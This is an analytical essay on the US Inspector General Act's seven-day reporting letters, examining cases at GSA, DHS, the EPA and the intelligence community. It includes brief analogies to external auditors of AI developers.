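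Joe Allen, the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, was preparing a letter to Congress about the agency's lack of cooperation when Trump fired him in November 2025, according to media reports that Public Citizen cites.

The timing does not prove that the warnings caused the removals, since Trump had also fired inspectors general who had issued no recent warning. But another inspector general deciding whether to write to Congress would have good reason to fear being fired. A seven-day letter does not protect the inspector general from removal, and it gives the agency head up to a week's notice before Congress receives it.

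Many of the inspectors general who now decide whether to send a letter are new. Katz and Alms (2026) report in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an article for the news site NOTUS, that Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before Trump made her the department's inspector general. Lerner and Rutledge, reporters at the news organization ProPublica, spoke with dozens of people who know these offices, some of whom doubted that the new inspectors general could work independently. A former adviser might send fewer letters, either because she is less willing to report the secretary to Congress or because she finds it easier to settle a problem in private.

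Some inspectors general are still willing to complain. Cuffari's March 2026 letter from the DHS Office of Inspector General came with a list of 11 unresolved requests for access. One was for a database that his office had first asked to use in April 2025 for a criminal investigation with national security implications. Another was holding up a review of how the Secret Service handles threat intelligence, which the office had begun after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump.

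Cuffari had asked the DHS secretary, Kristi Noem, for help on December 19, 2025. If he had made that request a seven-day letter, she would have had to send it to Congress by December 26. Instead, the committees received his complaint 73 days after he wrote to her, on March 2, 2026. He cited a reporting requirement in an appropriations law, admitted that it had technically expired, and said he had an "inherent obligation" to tell Congress.

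Cuffari's direct letter had the advantage of not passing through the secretary whose department he was accusing. He also attached the department's reply, so the committees could read both sides. But by December he considered the dispute serious, the department would not give way, and the seven-day provision was still in force. If he did not use a seven-day letter then, it is hard to think of many cases in which an inspector general would.

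The number of seven-day letters sent since January 2025 is not publicly known. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, the successor to the council that made the 1986 count, could run another survey. But the administration put the council's funding on hold in 2025, and it had to furlough 25 employees before some of the money came through (Newhouse 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*, Government Executive). Congress could get the figure more easily by making each office list its seven-day letters in the semiannual report, which neither the 22-item list nor the 16-item list requires.

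## Two letters that were never sent: the Las Vegas conference and the Secret Service messages

Two inspectors general who sent no seven-day letter later had to explain why Congress had heard so late about a serious problem. Brian Miller, of the General Services Administration (GSA), warned the head of his agency about an extravagant conference almost eleven months before Congress learned of it. By his own account, Joseph Cuffari, of DHS, knew for about five months that the Secret Service had erased text messages related to the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol before he told Congress.

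### What GSA's leaders knew

In October 2010, four of GSA's regions held a conference in Las Vegas for about 300 people. It had a budget of $250,000 and cost more than $800,000. GSA spent $75,000 on an exercise in which employees built bicycles for charity and $6,325 on commemorative coins. Employees also showed one bidder's offer to a competitor. These figures and the dates below come from the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's April 16, 2012 hearing, *Addressing GSA's Culture of Wasteful Spending*.

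GSA's deputy administrator, Susan Brita, had heard rumors about the conference and asked Miller to investigate. Miller testified that she came to his office in December 2010, but the administrator, Martha Johnson, dated the request to around late October.

| Date | Who heard about the conference |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | Brita takes her concerns to Miller's office |
| May 3, 2011 | Johnson and Brita receive Miller's interim report |
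| May 17, 2011 | Miller briefs Johnson in person |
| Within several weeks | Johnson's chief of staff tells a lawyer in the White House Counsel's Office |
| August 2011 | Miller briefs the new administrator of the organizer's region |
| February 2012 | Johnson receives the full report |
| April 2, 2012 | Miller publishes the report, and Congress learns of the inquiry |

Darrell Issa, the committee's Republican chairman, complained of an 11-month delay since the interim report. The inquiry was about 16 months old by then.

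Johnson said she could not remember the May briefing or seeing Miller's slides, although Brita had told her what they contained. In June 2011 she appointed a regional administrator to supervise Jeff Neely, the official who had organized the conference. But in November she approved a bonus of more than $9,000 for him, citing his results in leasing. She told the committee that she had judged his performance separately from his conduct and had not wanted to interfere with the investigation. Miller's deputy had told GSA in July to take no personnel action before the final report, but Miller testified that Johnson could still have refused the bonus.

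### Whether the conference called for a letter

The Las Vegas conference's cost alone makes a weak case for a seven-day letter, because other agencies held conferences that cost more per person. Nextgov's *Conference costs draw congressional ire* (2012) reports that Issa later asked ten agencies about 153 conferences, using the Las Vegas conference's $3,000 per person as a benchmark. The Defense Department had held 64 that cost more per person, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Issa asks DOD for info about 64 conferences costlier than GSA* (2012).

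The conduct makes a stronger case. Other agencies look to GSA as a model for contracting and conference planning, but its own employees broke the rules on both. Neely was both regional commissioner and acting regional administrator, so he supervised himself. Witnesses also told investigators that they feared retaliation, though Miller said much of that evidence emerged after his May 2011 briefing. This conduct looks flagrant, which is enough under the Act.

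Miller and Johnson already considered the matter serious in May 2011. Miller's deputy told Johnson at the briefing that an interim report was very unusual, and Johnson testified that she and her colleagues realized that month how serious the matter was. By warning Johnson, the agency head, before he finished investigating, Miller had in effect taken the first step of the seven-day procedure. The Act does not require a special label on such a warning, so Johnson arguably should have forwarded the interim report to Congress by May 10, 2011. But she could hardly have known to do so unless Miller told her he considered the problem particularly serious or flagrant.

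A letter would have come too late to prevent the conference, held seven months earlier. It might have made Johnson hesitate to approve the bonus, since Congress would already have known about Neely's conference. It would also have given Congress an earlier chance to look for similar spending elsewhere.

Within two weeks of the report's publication, GSA's acting administrator, Daniel Tangherlini, had given the agency's chief financial officer authority over regional finances and centralized the approval of travel and conferences. According to a Senate committee's page, *General Services Administration*, the committee's leaders immediately asked Tangherlini to review the whole agency and asked Miller to look into earlier conferences. The committee could have made the same requests in May 2011, but a private letter would have put less pressure on GSA than the public scandal did, so the changes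 might have come more slowly.

Miller testified that he waited because his office wanted to "nail down all the facts" and the report contained what it viewed as criminal conduct. The office had recommended criminal charges to the Justice Department. Those were good reasons to keep suspects' names and detailed evidence out of a letter, but they don't justify telling Congress nothing, especially when Miller had already briefed Neely's superiors and Johnson's chief of staff had told the White House. A short letter could have described the weak controls over regional spending without accusing anyone of a crime.

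Two academics drew different lessons in Government Executive's *Lawmaker seeks more frequent alerts from inspectors general*. Donald Kettl, of the University of Maryland, argued that investigators need time to look into allegations quietly, because an unfounded one could subject managers to intense publicity. Paul Light, of New York University, said a seven-day letter cannot reveal the nature of an investigation that might lead to criminal action but can cover a major breach in an agency's operations. Kettl was right about the danger of publicity, and a committee might leak a confidential letter. But by May 2011 Miller was confident enough in his findings to warn Johnson, and a letter like the one Light described would have carried little risk.

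### Issa's letter to 73 inspectors general

Miller acknowledged at the hearing that Issa wanted inspectors general to come to the committee "sooner, much sooner". He wrote to GSA's congressional committees on July 19, 2012, and told another House committee two weeks later that he had done so under his reporting duties. In *Statement of Honorable Brian D. Miller*, Miller (2012) noted that some of the committees had asked inspectors general to bring matters to their attention.

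Issa took his complaint to the other inspectors general as well. On August 3, 2012, he wrote to 73 of them and asked three questions:

- Had they sent any seven-day letters since January 1, 2009?
- Had they dealt with any serious or flagrant problems that they had not reported to Congress?
- How did they interpret their duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed"?

His main argument was that when an inspector general gets an agency to fix a problem by threatening to send a letter, Congress never learns that the problem existed. Nextgov's *Issa demands IGs keep reform committee informed* (2012) quotes his objection to using the "specter of communication with Congress for leverage". He wanted inspectors general to give Congress the information directly. The House Committee on Government Operations had taken a similar view in 1988.

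Issa was right about threats, but the Las Vegas conference is a poor example. Nothing in the hearing suggests that Miller threatened Johnson with a letter, and she accepted all his recommendations. He kept Congress waiting because he wanted to finish the investigation. An inspector general who never made threats could still cause the same delay.

Issa also argued that an earlier warning would have let Congress reconsider GSA's appropriations, but one conference cost too little to matter much in the budget of an agency with about 13,000 employees. Congress could have made better use of the warning by asking why a regional official could spend the money without headquarters' approval.

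In a hearing that May, Issa had proposed a much broader duty. He wanted Congress to hear "in due course" about anything an inspector general considered significant enough to tell the agency head, even informally. That rule would have covered Miller's interim report, but also many problems far less serious than those in the seven-day provision. Inspectors general might have hesitated to raise early concerns with the agency head. And "in due course" sets no deadline, so Miller could still have argued that he was waiting for the right time.

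When a case raised serious national security concerns, Issa asked inspectors general to notify the committees' chairs and senior minority members. Congress already used a similar arrangement for sensitive intelligence matters. The same approach would have suited the GSA case, because a few members could have learned of the problem without the whole committee receiving the details of a criminal investigation.

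The DOT Office of Inspector General (2012), which oversees the Transportation Department, replied on August 24 that it had sent no seven-day letters since the start of 2009 and knew of no particularly serious or flagrant problems that Congress had not heard about. The inspector general, Calvin Scovel, wrote that he took a broad view of his duty to inform Congress. Since January 2009 his office had provided testimony or statements for 31 hearings. It also briefed committee staff regularly and sent them a monthly report on its work.

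Scovel's reply shows how an office can stay in close touch with Congress without sending a seven-day letter. But he was judging his own record, and much of the contact he described concerned work already public. The monthly report listed new and completed audits, testimony and public investigative results, so it would not have revealed an open investigation like Miller's. Congress would have needed a private briefing to learn of one.

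The committee does not appear to have published a tally of the other replies. At least one office probably had a letter to report, because the one letter GAO found in its later survey was dated May 2009. Without the replies, outsiders cannot tell whether the other inspectors general had few serious problems to report, informed Congress in other ways or kept quiet.

The argument continued in May 2013, when Issa invoked the seven-day rule against the Treasury Department's inspector general for taxes. Issa thought the inspector general should have told Congress about the findings of an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (TheBlaze, *Emails Released*, 2013). Light had recommended legislation to clarify when an inspector general should send a letter, but Congress has still not passed any.

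### When Cuffari learned of the missing messages

Cuffari's case began on January 16, 2021, when four House committee chairs asked DHS, which includes the Secret Service, and other agencies for all records related to the Capitol attack. On January 27, the Secret Service reportedly began a system migration that erased text messages related to the attack. On February 26, Cuffari's office, which was conducting its own investigation, asked the Secret Service for electronic communications.

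House committee chairs Carolyn Maloney (Oversight) and Bennie Thompson (Homeland Security) set out this sequence in a letter to Cuffari on July 26, 2022 (House Oversight Committee, 2022). Cuffari had told Congress about the erasure on July 13.

Two semiannual reports had reached Congress before then. The report of November 29, 2021, disclosed that DHS had "significantly delayed" access to records for the January 6 review, but it did not name the Secret Service. It also gave the impression that the problem was easing by noting that the DHS secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had reminded employees to cooperate and that the office had begun receiving records. The next report, on June 14, 2022, named the Secret Service as the source of a significant delay but did not mention that text messages were missing.

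There are three different dates for when Cuffari or his office learned of the loss:

| Date of discovery | Basis for the date | Time until Congress heard |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | News reports that the chairs cited | About 14 months |
| December 2021 | Briefings that Cuffari's office and the Secret Service gave committee staff | About 7 months |
| February 2022 | Cuffari's testimony at a House hearing on June 6, 2023 | About 5 months |

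The December and February dates could both be right, because Cuffari's staff may have known before he did. The difference matters because the Act requires a report when "the Inspector General" becomes aware of the problem. On a literal reading, the duty does not begin if only a deputy knows. A similar rule for an AI developer's auditors would need to specify whose knowledge counts.

Even the February date leaves a long delay. If Cuffari had learned on the last day of the month and reported to Mayorkas that day, Congress should have heard by March 7, 2022, 128 days before it did.

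### What the chairs said the Act required

Maloney and Thompson accused Cuffari of failing to report two problems promptly: the Secret Service's refusal to provide information and the erasure of its messages. They cited his duty to report such problems immediately and pointed out that he had not sent Mayorkas a seven-day letter about the refusal. They asked him to step aside and let another inspector general investigate the erasure.

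The erasure met the threshold for a seven-day letter once Cuffari knew about it, because the missing messages were potential evidence about an attack on Congress and disappeared after Congress had asked DHS for its records. The loss may have been an accident, and therefore not "flagrant", but it was still "particularly serious".

The refusal to provide information is harder to judge. In October 2021 Cuffari reportedly considered issuing a management alert, a warning to the department, about access to the texts, but decided it was unnecessary. If the Secret Service had really been blocking his investigation for months, he should have sent a letter.

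But the chairs soon released evidence that complicated their accusation. On August 1 the House Oversight Committee's *Chairs Maloney and Thompson Release New Evidence on DHS IG's Handling* (2022) described an email of July 27, 2021, in which one of Cuffari's deputies, Thomas Kait, told a DHS official that the office no longer requested the Secret Service's text messages about January 6. The office did not submit a new request until December 3. During those four months, the Secret Service could hardly have been refusing a request that the office had withdrawn.

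The chairs also said that in February 2022 Kait had removed criticism of DHS from a memorandum, which had emphasized the importance of the texts and faulted the department for not complying with the December request. If the chairs' account is right, Cuffari's office was partly responsible for the failure, and he would have had to admit that in an honest letter to Mayorkas.

A letter probably could not have saved the messages on the Secret Service's phones, which were reportedly gone before Cuffari's office asked for any records. But it might have helped investigators recover some of them. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general recovered thousands of missing FBI texts with help from forensic specialists. An earlier warning would also have given Congress more time to look for copies on other people's phones.

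Investigators might also have needed messages from other phones. In January 2022, Cuffari's office learned that Ken Cuccinelli, one of the top two political officials at DHS on January 6, had been using his personal phone, but the office did not collect the phone's messages. In February, it learned that texts from Cuccinelli and the other official, Chad Wolf, were inaccessible. If Congress had received a letter in March, it could have pressed for those records then.

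Confidentiality is a weaker excuse here than in the GSA case. Congress already knew about the January 6 review, and the Secret Service knew that its messages were missing. A short letter reporting the loss would have told possible suspects very little. Cuffari's office was still investigating the erasure in June 2023, almost a year after he told Congress about it, so the open investigation had not prevented disclosure.

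Cuffari declined to hand over all the documents the chairs requested and blocked his employees from giving interviews. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2023) called for his resignation in a letter that included his testimony about when he learned of the erasure and called even a five-month delay "inexcusable". The letter also criticized him for deleting business texts from his government phone. He had said he did not consider those texts federal records.

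According to SC Media's *Lawmakers accuse DHS watchdog of obstruction in probe of Secret Service texts*, the chairs also treated his refusals to cooperate with them as a breach of the seven-day provision. That reading is too broad, because the provision covers problems that an inspector general discovers in the agency and does not govern how an inspector general must answer a committee's request for documents.

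The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* cites claims that the Integrity Committee selectively investigated complaints against Cuffari, a Trump appointee, after he criticized the Biden administration's border policies. Those claims might justify caution about some attacks on him, but they don't explain why Congress had to wait until July 2022.

The Act did not let Cuffari's staff send a seven-day letter themselves if they thought he was wrong to wait. Congress created the Integrity Committee's urgent report only in December 2022, five months after he told Congress about the erasure, and even that report would have had to go through him.

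## Two letters that were sent: the Chemical Safety Board and the EPA chief of staff

The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general has sent at least two seven-day letters, both about officials who refused to give the office information. Arthur Elkins sent the first in September 2013 to the chairman of the Chemical Safety Board, a small independent agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. Charles Sheehan, the acting inspector general, sent the second in October 2019 about the EPA's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson.

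### The chairman's private emails

The EPA's inspector general also oversees the Chemical Safety Board, under an appropriations law. In February 2013, Elkins's office received a complaint that Board chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso and two other senior officials were using private email accounts for official business. In May his investigators asked three times for the emails about the Board's work that Moure-Eraso had sent from private accounts since January 2012. They directed the requests to Moure-Eraso, Board general counsel Richard Loeb, and Peter Broida, a private attorney who represented the Board in whistleblower cases.

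According to Elkins's testimony to Congress, *Lack of cooperation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board* (2014), Broida supplied some records, several of them heavily redacted, and withheld others. Moure-Eraso and Loeb supplied nothing. On August 7, 2013, Moure-Eraso refused in writing. The next day Elkins told him to expect a seven-day letter unless the records arrived by August 23. When the Board asked for more time, Elkins extended the deadline to August 29. The Board admitted on August 27 that it had the documents, but two days later it again refused to supply them. Elkins sent the letter on September 5, so Congress had to receive it by September 12.

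Moure-Eraso objected that most of the emails were between the Board's staff and its outside lawyer. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep legal advice from its opponents, but a client who shows the advice to someone else can lose that protection. He feared that people with claims against the Board could then demand the emails too. A law professor whom the Board had paid for an opinion agreed with him.

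Elkins replied that giving the emails to an inspector general would not waive the privilege. He also argued that the Act gives inspectors general access to all agency records, with no exception for legal advice. He called the opposite reading "implausible" in the seven-day letter, which is quoted in the Washington Examiner's *EPA IG tells chemical safety board to produce documents*.

Elkins had the better argument about access. If privilege were an exception, an agency could keep almost any message from its inspector general by copying in a lawyer. The Board's worry about waiving privilege was more reasonable, particularly as its inspector general worked at another agency. The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) questioned in *Myopic IG Demand for Total Access Often Misses Mark* why Elkins considered that worry a "flagrant" abuse. But even if Moure-Eraso's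 legal concern was sincere, it was a poor arrangement for him to decide whether investigators could read his own emails in an inquiry into his own conduct.

Moure-Eraso forwarded the letter to Congress, as Elkins (2015) recounts in *Chemical Safety and Hazard Board*, a memorandum to President Obama. The forwarding duty worked even though the agency head was himself under investigation. But Moure-Eraso still withheld the emails, and the seven-day provision gave Elkins no further step to take. In November 2013, Elkins reported the refusal to Congress again in his semiannual report, as the law then required, but this did not get him the emails either.

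### How the emails came out

The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the Board on June 19, 2014, 287 days after Elkins sent his letter. Elkins told the members that a seven-day letter was "without teeth" unless Congress followed up. Members of both parties criticized Moure-Eraso's management and called for him to resign, according to The Hill's *Chemical board still not cooperating, investigator says*. Issa, the committee's chairman, told Moure-Eraso to comply, and Moure-Eraso promised to cooperate more.

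A week later the Board produced some documents, but Elkins said none were emails Moure-Eraso had sent from a private account. In July Elkins gave Moure-Eraso five days to hand over the rest and certify in writing that he had.

Most of the missing records probably arrived that summer, ten to twelve months after the letter. PEER wrote in September that Elkins had obtained them. In November he told Congress in his next semiannual report that the Board had "substantially, but still not fully" complied. Two months later, he wrote in a memorandum to Obama only that the Board had turned over the emails. He may have received the rest in between, or he may have left out the qualification.

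Elkins concluded in that memorandum that Moure-Eraso, Loeb and the Board's managing director had violated federal records law by using private accounts to keep some business off the Board's systems. He found no basis for prosecution and left any discipline to Obama, who had appointed Moure-Eraso.

PEER was too harsh in dismissing the records as having little value because the whistleblowers' underlying complaints seemed baseless. The emails included discussions of the Board's investigation of the Deepwater Horizon disaster and its backlog of cases. But Moure-Eraso and Loeb had admitted in interviews in March 2013, two months before the first request, that they used private accounts. Elkins already knew this central fact when he sent the letter, though he still needed the emails to show what the officials had used the accounts for.

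### Jackson's two refusals

The 2019 letter concerned an audit and a separate investigation. In May 2017 Deborah Swackhamer, who chaired one of the EPA's scientific advisory boards, testified before a House committee. Jackson had obtained her testimony before its release and contacted her about it. Members of Congress asked the inspector general to look into possible interference. In an interview on October 3, 2019, auditors asked Jackson who had given him the testimony, and he refused to tell them.

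The inspector general's office has not said publicly what the investigation was about. Government Executive's *IG Warns of 'Ruinous' Relationship With EPA Over Failures to Cooperate* describes it as a personnel matter. According to the inspector general's office, Jackson walked out of an interview on July 24 before the agents had finished. They began trying to schedule a second one in September. Jackson insisted on knowing the subject first, and the agents said only that the topics would be the same or similar. On October 9 he wrote that he would not take part and told them not to contact him again unless they had more information.

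Sheehan then went to Jackson's superiors, EPA administrator Andrew Wheeler and associate deputy administrator Doug Benevento. Most of the dates below come from the inspector general's *Seven Day Letter* (2019) and its list of earlier emails.

| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 15 and 16 | Sheehan's staff ask Wheeler and Benevento to direct Jackson to cooperate |
| October 18 | Sheehan meets Benevento and the EPA's general counsel, Matthew Leopold |
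| October 21 | Jackson again refuses to name his source but offers investigators written answers |
| October 24 | Sheehan emails Wheeler a draft of the seven-day letter and sets a deadline of October 28 |
| October 29 | Sheehan sends the signed letter |
| November 5 | Wheeler forwards it to Congress |
| November 6 | Sheehan's office publishes it |

Sheehan's later report on the audit gives the meeting date as October 17, but his letter and Leopold's legal opinion both give October 18, which is probably correct.

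Jackson wrote in his October 21 email to the auditors that he would not "involve others or point fingers". He ended the email with "Welcome to Washington". He later said he meant that nobody in Washington ever hears the whole story, and that he had thought the line was funny.

Sheehan named five congressional committees in his letter and asked Wheeler to tell him when he had sent it to them. The Act refers only to the "appropriate" committees, so the list made it harder for Wheeler to leave out an unfriendly one. Sheehan also described the unfinished investigation without revealing its subject. An inspector general in Miller's position at GSA could have protected a criminal inquiry the same way.

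### The EPA's defense

Wheeler forwarded the letter on the last permitted day. The EPA's response included a letter from Jackson and a legal opinion from Leopold.

Jackson denied that he had delayed or refused to cooperate. He said he had met with the inspector general's office at least 27 times since 2017. He also said he had dealt with hundreds of personnel matters and wanted to know which one the investigators meant so that he could prepare. In emails quoted in the Washington Examiner's *EPA fights agency watchdog accusations chief of staff stonewalled investigations*, he accused the investigators of harassing his assistant and of a "bait and switch" meant to trap him into inconsistent answers.

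Leopold made a broader argument in his opinion, which the EPA (2019) published in a revised version dated November 8. He first noted that the Act lets inspectors general subpoena documents but not witnesses, as the Supreme Court had said in a 1999 case about NASA's inspector general. He read the clause on access to "records" and "other materials" as covering documents and physical evidence, because every item listed before "other materials" is a kind of document. He also pointed out that members of Congress had recently proposed a power to subpoena witnesses, which suggested that inspectors general did not already have it.

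An inspector general may still ask the agency for information or assistance, but the Act requires the agency head to provide it only "insofar as is practicable". Leopold concluded that Wheeler decided what was practicable. An inspector general who thought the agency's response was unreasonable could complain to Congress.

On the audit, Leopold argued that asking how Jackson got the testimony intruded on relations between Congress and the executive branch. He wrote that the EPA's usual process for sending testimony to Congress already went through the chief of staff, and that the auditors did not need the source's name to improve the agency's operations. The EPA later responded that Jackson had reviewed the testimony to check its account of how the agency reappointed advisers.

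Leopold also believed Wheeler had met his legal obligations. Benevento had met Sheehan, and Jackson had then offered written answers. On November 5, the day the letter was due in Congress, Wheeler called Sheehan and offered a second interview with Jackson. Leopold and Benevento called afterward to arrange it. They asked Sheehan to withdraw the letter as moot or to "toll" it, which would have suspended the seven-day deadline. Sheehan refused. Wheeler told the committees that this refusal was "troubling" and undermined the cooperative relationship between the EPA and its inspector general.

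### Sheehan's reply

Sheehan answered Leopold's first version point by point on November 7, in *Reply of Acting EPA Inspector General to General Counsel Memorandum* (2019). He said the Act gave him no power to suspend the deadline, because the agency head "shall transmit" the letter within seven days. He denied refusing the interview. He said he had encouraged it on November 5 and told his staff to expect a call from Jackson, but that Jackson had still not contacted them by November 7.

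Sheehan also rejected the claim that the two sides were still working out an arrangement when he sent the letter. His office had asked repeatedly for weeks, and nobody at the EPA had replied to the draft. He added that Leopold had apparently used an outdated copy of the Act, since Leopold's first opinion said that a section Sheehan had cited did not exist. Leopold discussed that section at length in his revised opinion.

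Sheehan's argument was weaker on the power to compel interviews. He dismissed the authority Leopold cited as a remark in a dissenting opinion, but the revised opinion also quotes the Supreme Court's majority. Sheehan claimed an "absolute" right to conduct interviews, but he could not force Jackson to attend one.

An agency head's duty to assist an inspector general is more important because the inspector general cannot compel a witness to testify. Leopold did not explain why it would have been impracticable for Wheeler to tell his chief of staff to answer one question. Wheeler had told all EPA employees in August 2018 that cooperation with the inspector general was "imperative and expected".

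The constitutional argument was also weak. Leopold relied partly on the Justice Department's 1977 review of the draft inspector general bill, but Congress changed the reporting lines before passing the Act in 1978. Legal Planet's 2019 commentary *EPA v. the Inspector General* found little constitutional basis for the related idea that executive officials need a superior's permission to report to Congress. Leopold himself accepted that a dissatisfied inspector general could complain to Congress, as Sheehan had done.

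Wheeler had some reason to complain about the refusal to withdraw the letter, since an agency head has less reason to give way if the letter will go to Congress regardless. But Sheehan had sent the draft five days before the final letter, and Jackson could have avoided the letter by cooperating by October 28. Withdrawing it on November 5 would have rewarded a promise made on the last day and left one of the two refusals unresolved. Congress might also not have learned of the dispute, the result Issa had objected to in 2012.

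### What happened after Congress had the letter

Sheehan finished the audit without an answer, and on December 10 he reported in *Despite Requirements of Inspector General Act* (2019) that Jackson's refusal had kept auditors from finding out how Jackson got the testimony.

Sheehan also responded to Leopold's separation-of-powers argument, saying Leopold raised it only after the seven-day letter forced the agency to respond. The previous inspector general had sent the administrator's office his plan for the review in November 2017. The EPA had not objected then, when the work began in August 2019, or at the October meeting. The timing suggests that the argument was not Jackson's original reason for refusing, though it doesn't prove the argument wrong.

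The Democratic chairs of three House committees wrote to Wheeler two days later. *Committee Chairs to Wheeler* (2019), a House Oversight Committee press release, made their letter public on December 13. The chairs urged him to withdraw a legal memorandum they called "baseless" and tell all staff to cooperate. They also asked for a briefing by December 20.

Jackson sat for the interview on December 18, 50 days after the date of the seven-day letter. Sheehan told Congress about it on January 16, 2020, in a letter that Bogardus (2020) describes in *Clash with IG over chief of staff cools down*. The two sides had spent a month negotiating conditions. Jackson did not get the questions in advance or have an EPA lawyer present, but he learned the agents' names and the general subject. That was close to what he had demanded in October, so Sheehan's office probably could have interviewed him earlier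 by making the same concession then.

Sheehan told the committees that he considered Jackson's cooperation with the investigation complete, though late. Jackson never answered the auditors' question.

The EPA did not give up its legal position either. According to a news summary on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website, the chairs said that at a January briefing Leopold had seemed to back away from many of his claims. On April 3 they again asked Wheeler to revoke the opinion, calling it "legally deficient". He declined, so a later official could use the opinion to refuse an interview.

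### What the two letters achieved

The agency heads forwarded both letters to Congress but disputed their contents. The deadline probably helped Sheehan most. Jackson's superiors had sent Sheehan's office nothing since October 21, and Wheeler offered the interview on the day the letter was due. The Hill's *EPA watchdog slams agency head as his chief of staff refuses to comply with investigations* also attributed the offer to Sheehan's warning. The committees' attention may then have helped bring about the interview, which Jackson attended six days after the chairs wrote to Wheeler.

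Publicity raised the cost of refusing, but it came from Sheehan's decision to publish the letter and not from the seven-day provision.

Neither letter forced an official to hand over information. The Board withheld the emails for more than nine months, until a committee questioned its chairman in public. At the EPA, Jackson kept his source secret and Wheeler kept the legal opinion despite two letters from the chairs. The outcomes may have differed because members of both parties pressed the Board, while the three chairs who wrote to Wheeler were all Democrats dealing with a Republican administration. Another possible reason is that Moure-Eraso had to answer members' questions in person. Two cases cannot show which mattered more, but in both the result depended heavily on what Congress did after it received the letter.

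### Obstruction and danger

Elkins and Sheehan used the provision to report that officials were blocking their work, not to warn of a danger to the public. Two inspectors general had used it similarly in the early years, to complain about their budgets.

Elkins had a possible public-safety case at the same agency, because if nobody finds out why a chemical plant exploded, other plants may keep running with the same fault. His auditors found that 65 accidents in 2012 fell within the Chemical Safety Board's responsibility, but the Board opened an investigation into only one. The share of investigations it finished on time fell from 100 percent in fiscal year 2008 to 25 percent in 2012, and six had been open for more than three years.

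Elkins included the uninvestigated accidents in a routine list of management challenges, which he gave the Board on September 9, 2013, four days after the seven-day letter about emails. A seven-day letter about the accidents would arguably have met the legal test too. The Board blamed a lack of resources, which Congress was better placed to fix than Moure-Eraso was.

Obstruction is easier to report than a safety problem. An inspector general sees a refusal firsthand and can prove it with a few emails, while it may take months to establish how serious a safety problem is. A letter about a refusal need not reveal what the investigation has found. Inspectors general have also usually saved the seven-day letter for problems an agency will not fix on its own. An agency that accepts a safety recommendation can promise to act on it, even if slowly, but an official who rejects a request for documents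 has already declined to fix the problem. An AI developer's auditors could follow the same pattern, reporting urgently when managers deny them access to a model but waiting until the next routine report when they have examined a model and found it dangerous.

The evidence for this pattern is limited, because both letters came from one office and three of the first eight letters did concern serious problems in agency programs. Obstruction also does not reliably lead to a letter. In 2014 Elkins complained in his semiannual report that the EPA's Office of Homeland Security was withholding critical information about threats, employee misconduct and computer intrusions, but no seven-day letter about it is publicly known.

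## Two intelligence complaints that stalled on the way to Congress

Moure-Eraso and Wheeler both forwarded letters they disliked. In September 2019 Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, received a similar report on a complaint about the President's conduct and did not forward it by the deadline. The director coordinates the US intelligence agencies and answers to the President. Six years later, a complaint about another director, Tulsi Gabbard, took more than eight months to reach members of Congress. Both complaints went through a special procedure for intelligence employees, which has its own seven-day forwarding rule.

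### How an urgent concern reaches Congress

The general whistleblower laws exclude employees of the intelligence agencies. *Interfering with the Watchman* (Coogle, 2020) explains that Congress gave them a separate channel in a 1998 law. Congress later created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, who can also receive their complaints.

The procedure starts with an employee or contractor who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern". In 2019 the main definition covered a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency. The matter had to involve classified information and relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. Disagreements over public policy did not count.

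The inspector general has 14 calendar days from receiving the complaint to decide whether it appears credible, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director, who has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. A credible complaint should therefore reach the committees within 21 days.

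If the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees. But the employee must first notify the director, through the inspector general, and get the director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely. Neither the 14-day nor the seven-day deadline applies to those instructions.

| | Seven-day letter | Urgent concern |
|---|---|---|
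| Who starts it | The inspector general | An employee or contractor |
| Inspector general's step | Report immediately on becoming aware of the problem | Judge credibility within 14 days |
| Agency head's step | Forward within seven days, with any comments | Forward within seven days, with any comments |
| When the seven days start | Not stated | When the director receives the report |
| Who receives it | The appropriate committees | The intelligence committees |

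Like a seven-day letter, an urgent concern may have to pass through the person it accuses. This is riskier for an urgent concern because the information is usually classified. Sheehan could publish his letter about the EPA, but an intelligence employee who published classified information without permission could be committing a crime.

### August and September 2019

On August 12, 2019, the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, received a complaint about President Trump's July 25 phone call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complainant had heard from White House officials that Trump pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a potential opponent in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter.

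Atkinson found some signs that the complainant favored a rival candidate, but he concluded that the allegations appeared credible and amounted to an urgent concern. He sent the complaint to Maguire on the last of the 14 days he had to review it.

| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 12 | Atkinson receives the complaint |
| August 26 | He sends it to Maguire |
| September 2 | Maguire's seven days end |
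| September 3 | The Justice Department's legal office concludes that Maguire need not forward it |
| September 9 | Atkinson tells the House intelligence committee's leaders that the complaint exists |
| September 13 | Maguire's general counsel explains the decision to both committees |
| September 17 | Atkinson reports that he and Maguire have reached an impasse |
| September 25 | The complaint becomes public in redacted form |

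Adam Schiff, the committee's Democratic chairman, calculated in a letter to Maguire that the deadline was September 2 (Schiff 2019). The department's lawyers finished their opinion the day after that deadline. If they were right, Maguire had no deadline, but he had let the seven days run out before he had their written opinion.

On September 9, Atkinson told Schiff and the committee's senior Republican, Devin Nunes, that he had found a credible urgent concern and that Maguire had not forwarded it (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He did not say what it was about. He thought Maguire was acting in good faith but departing from past practice. In the past, even when the inspector general's office had decided that a complaint was not an urgent concern, the director had still told the office to send it to the committees.

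Maguire's general counsel, Jason Klitenic, answered four days later in a letter from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019). Schiff had written that the director must forward every complaint the inspector general sends him. Klitenic replied that the procedure applied only to an "urgent concern", a term the law defined.

### The Justice Department's argument

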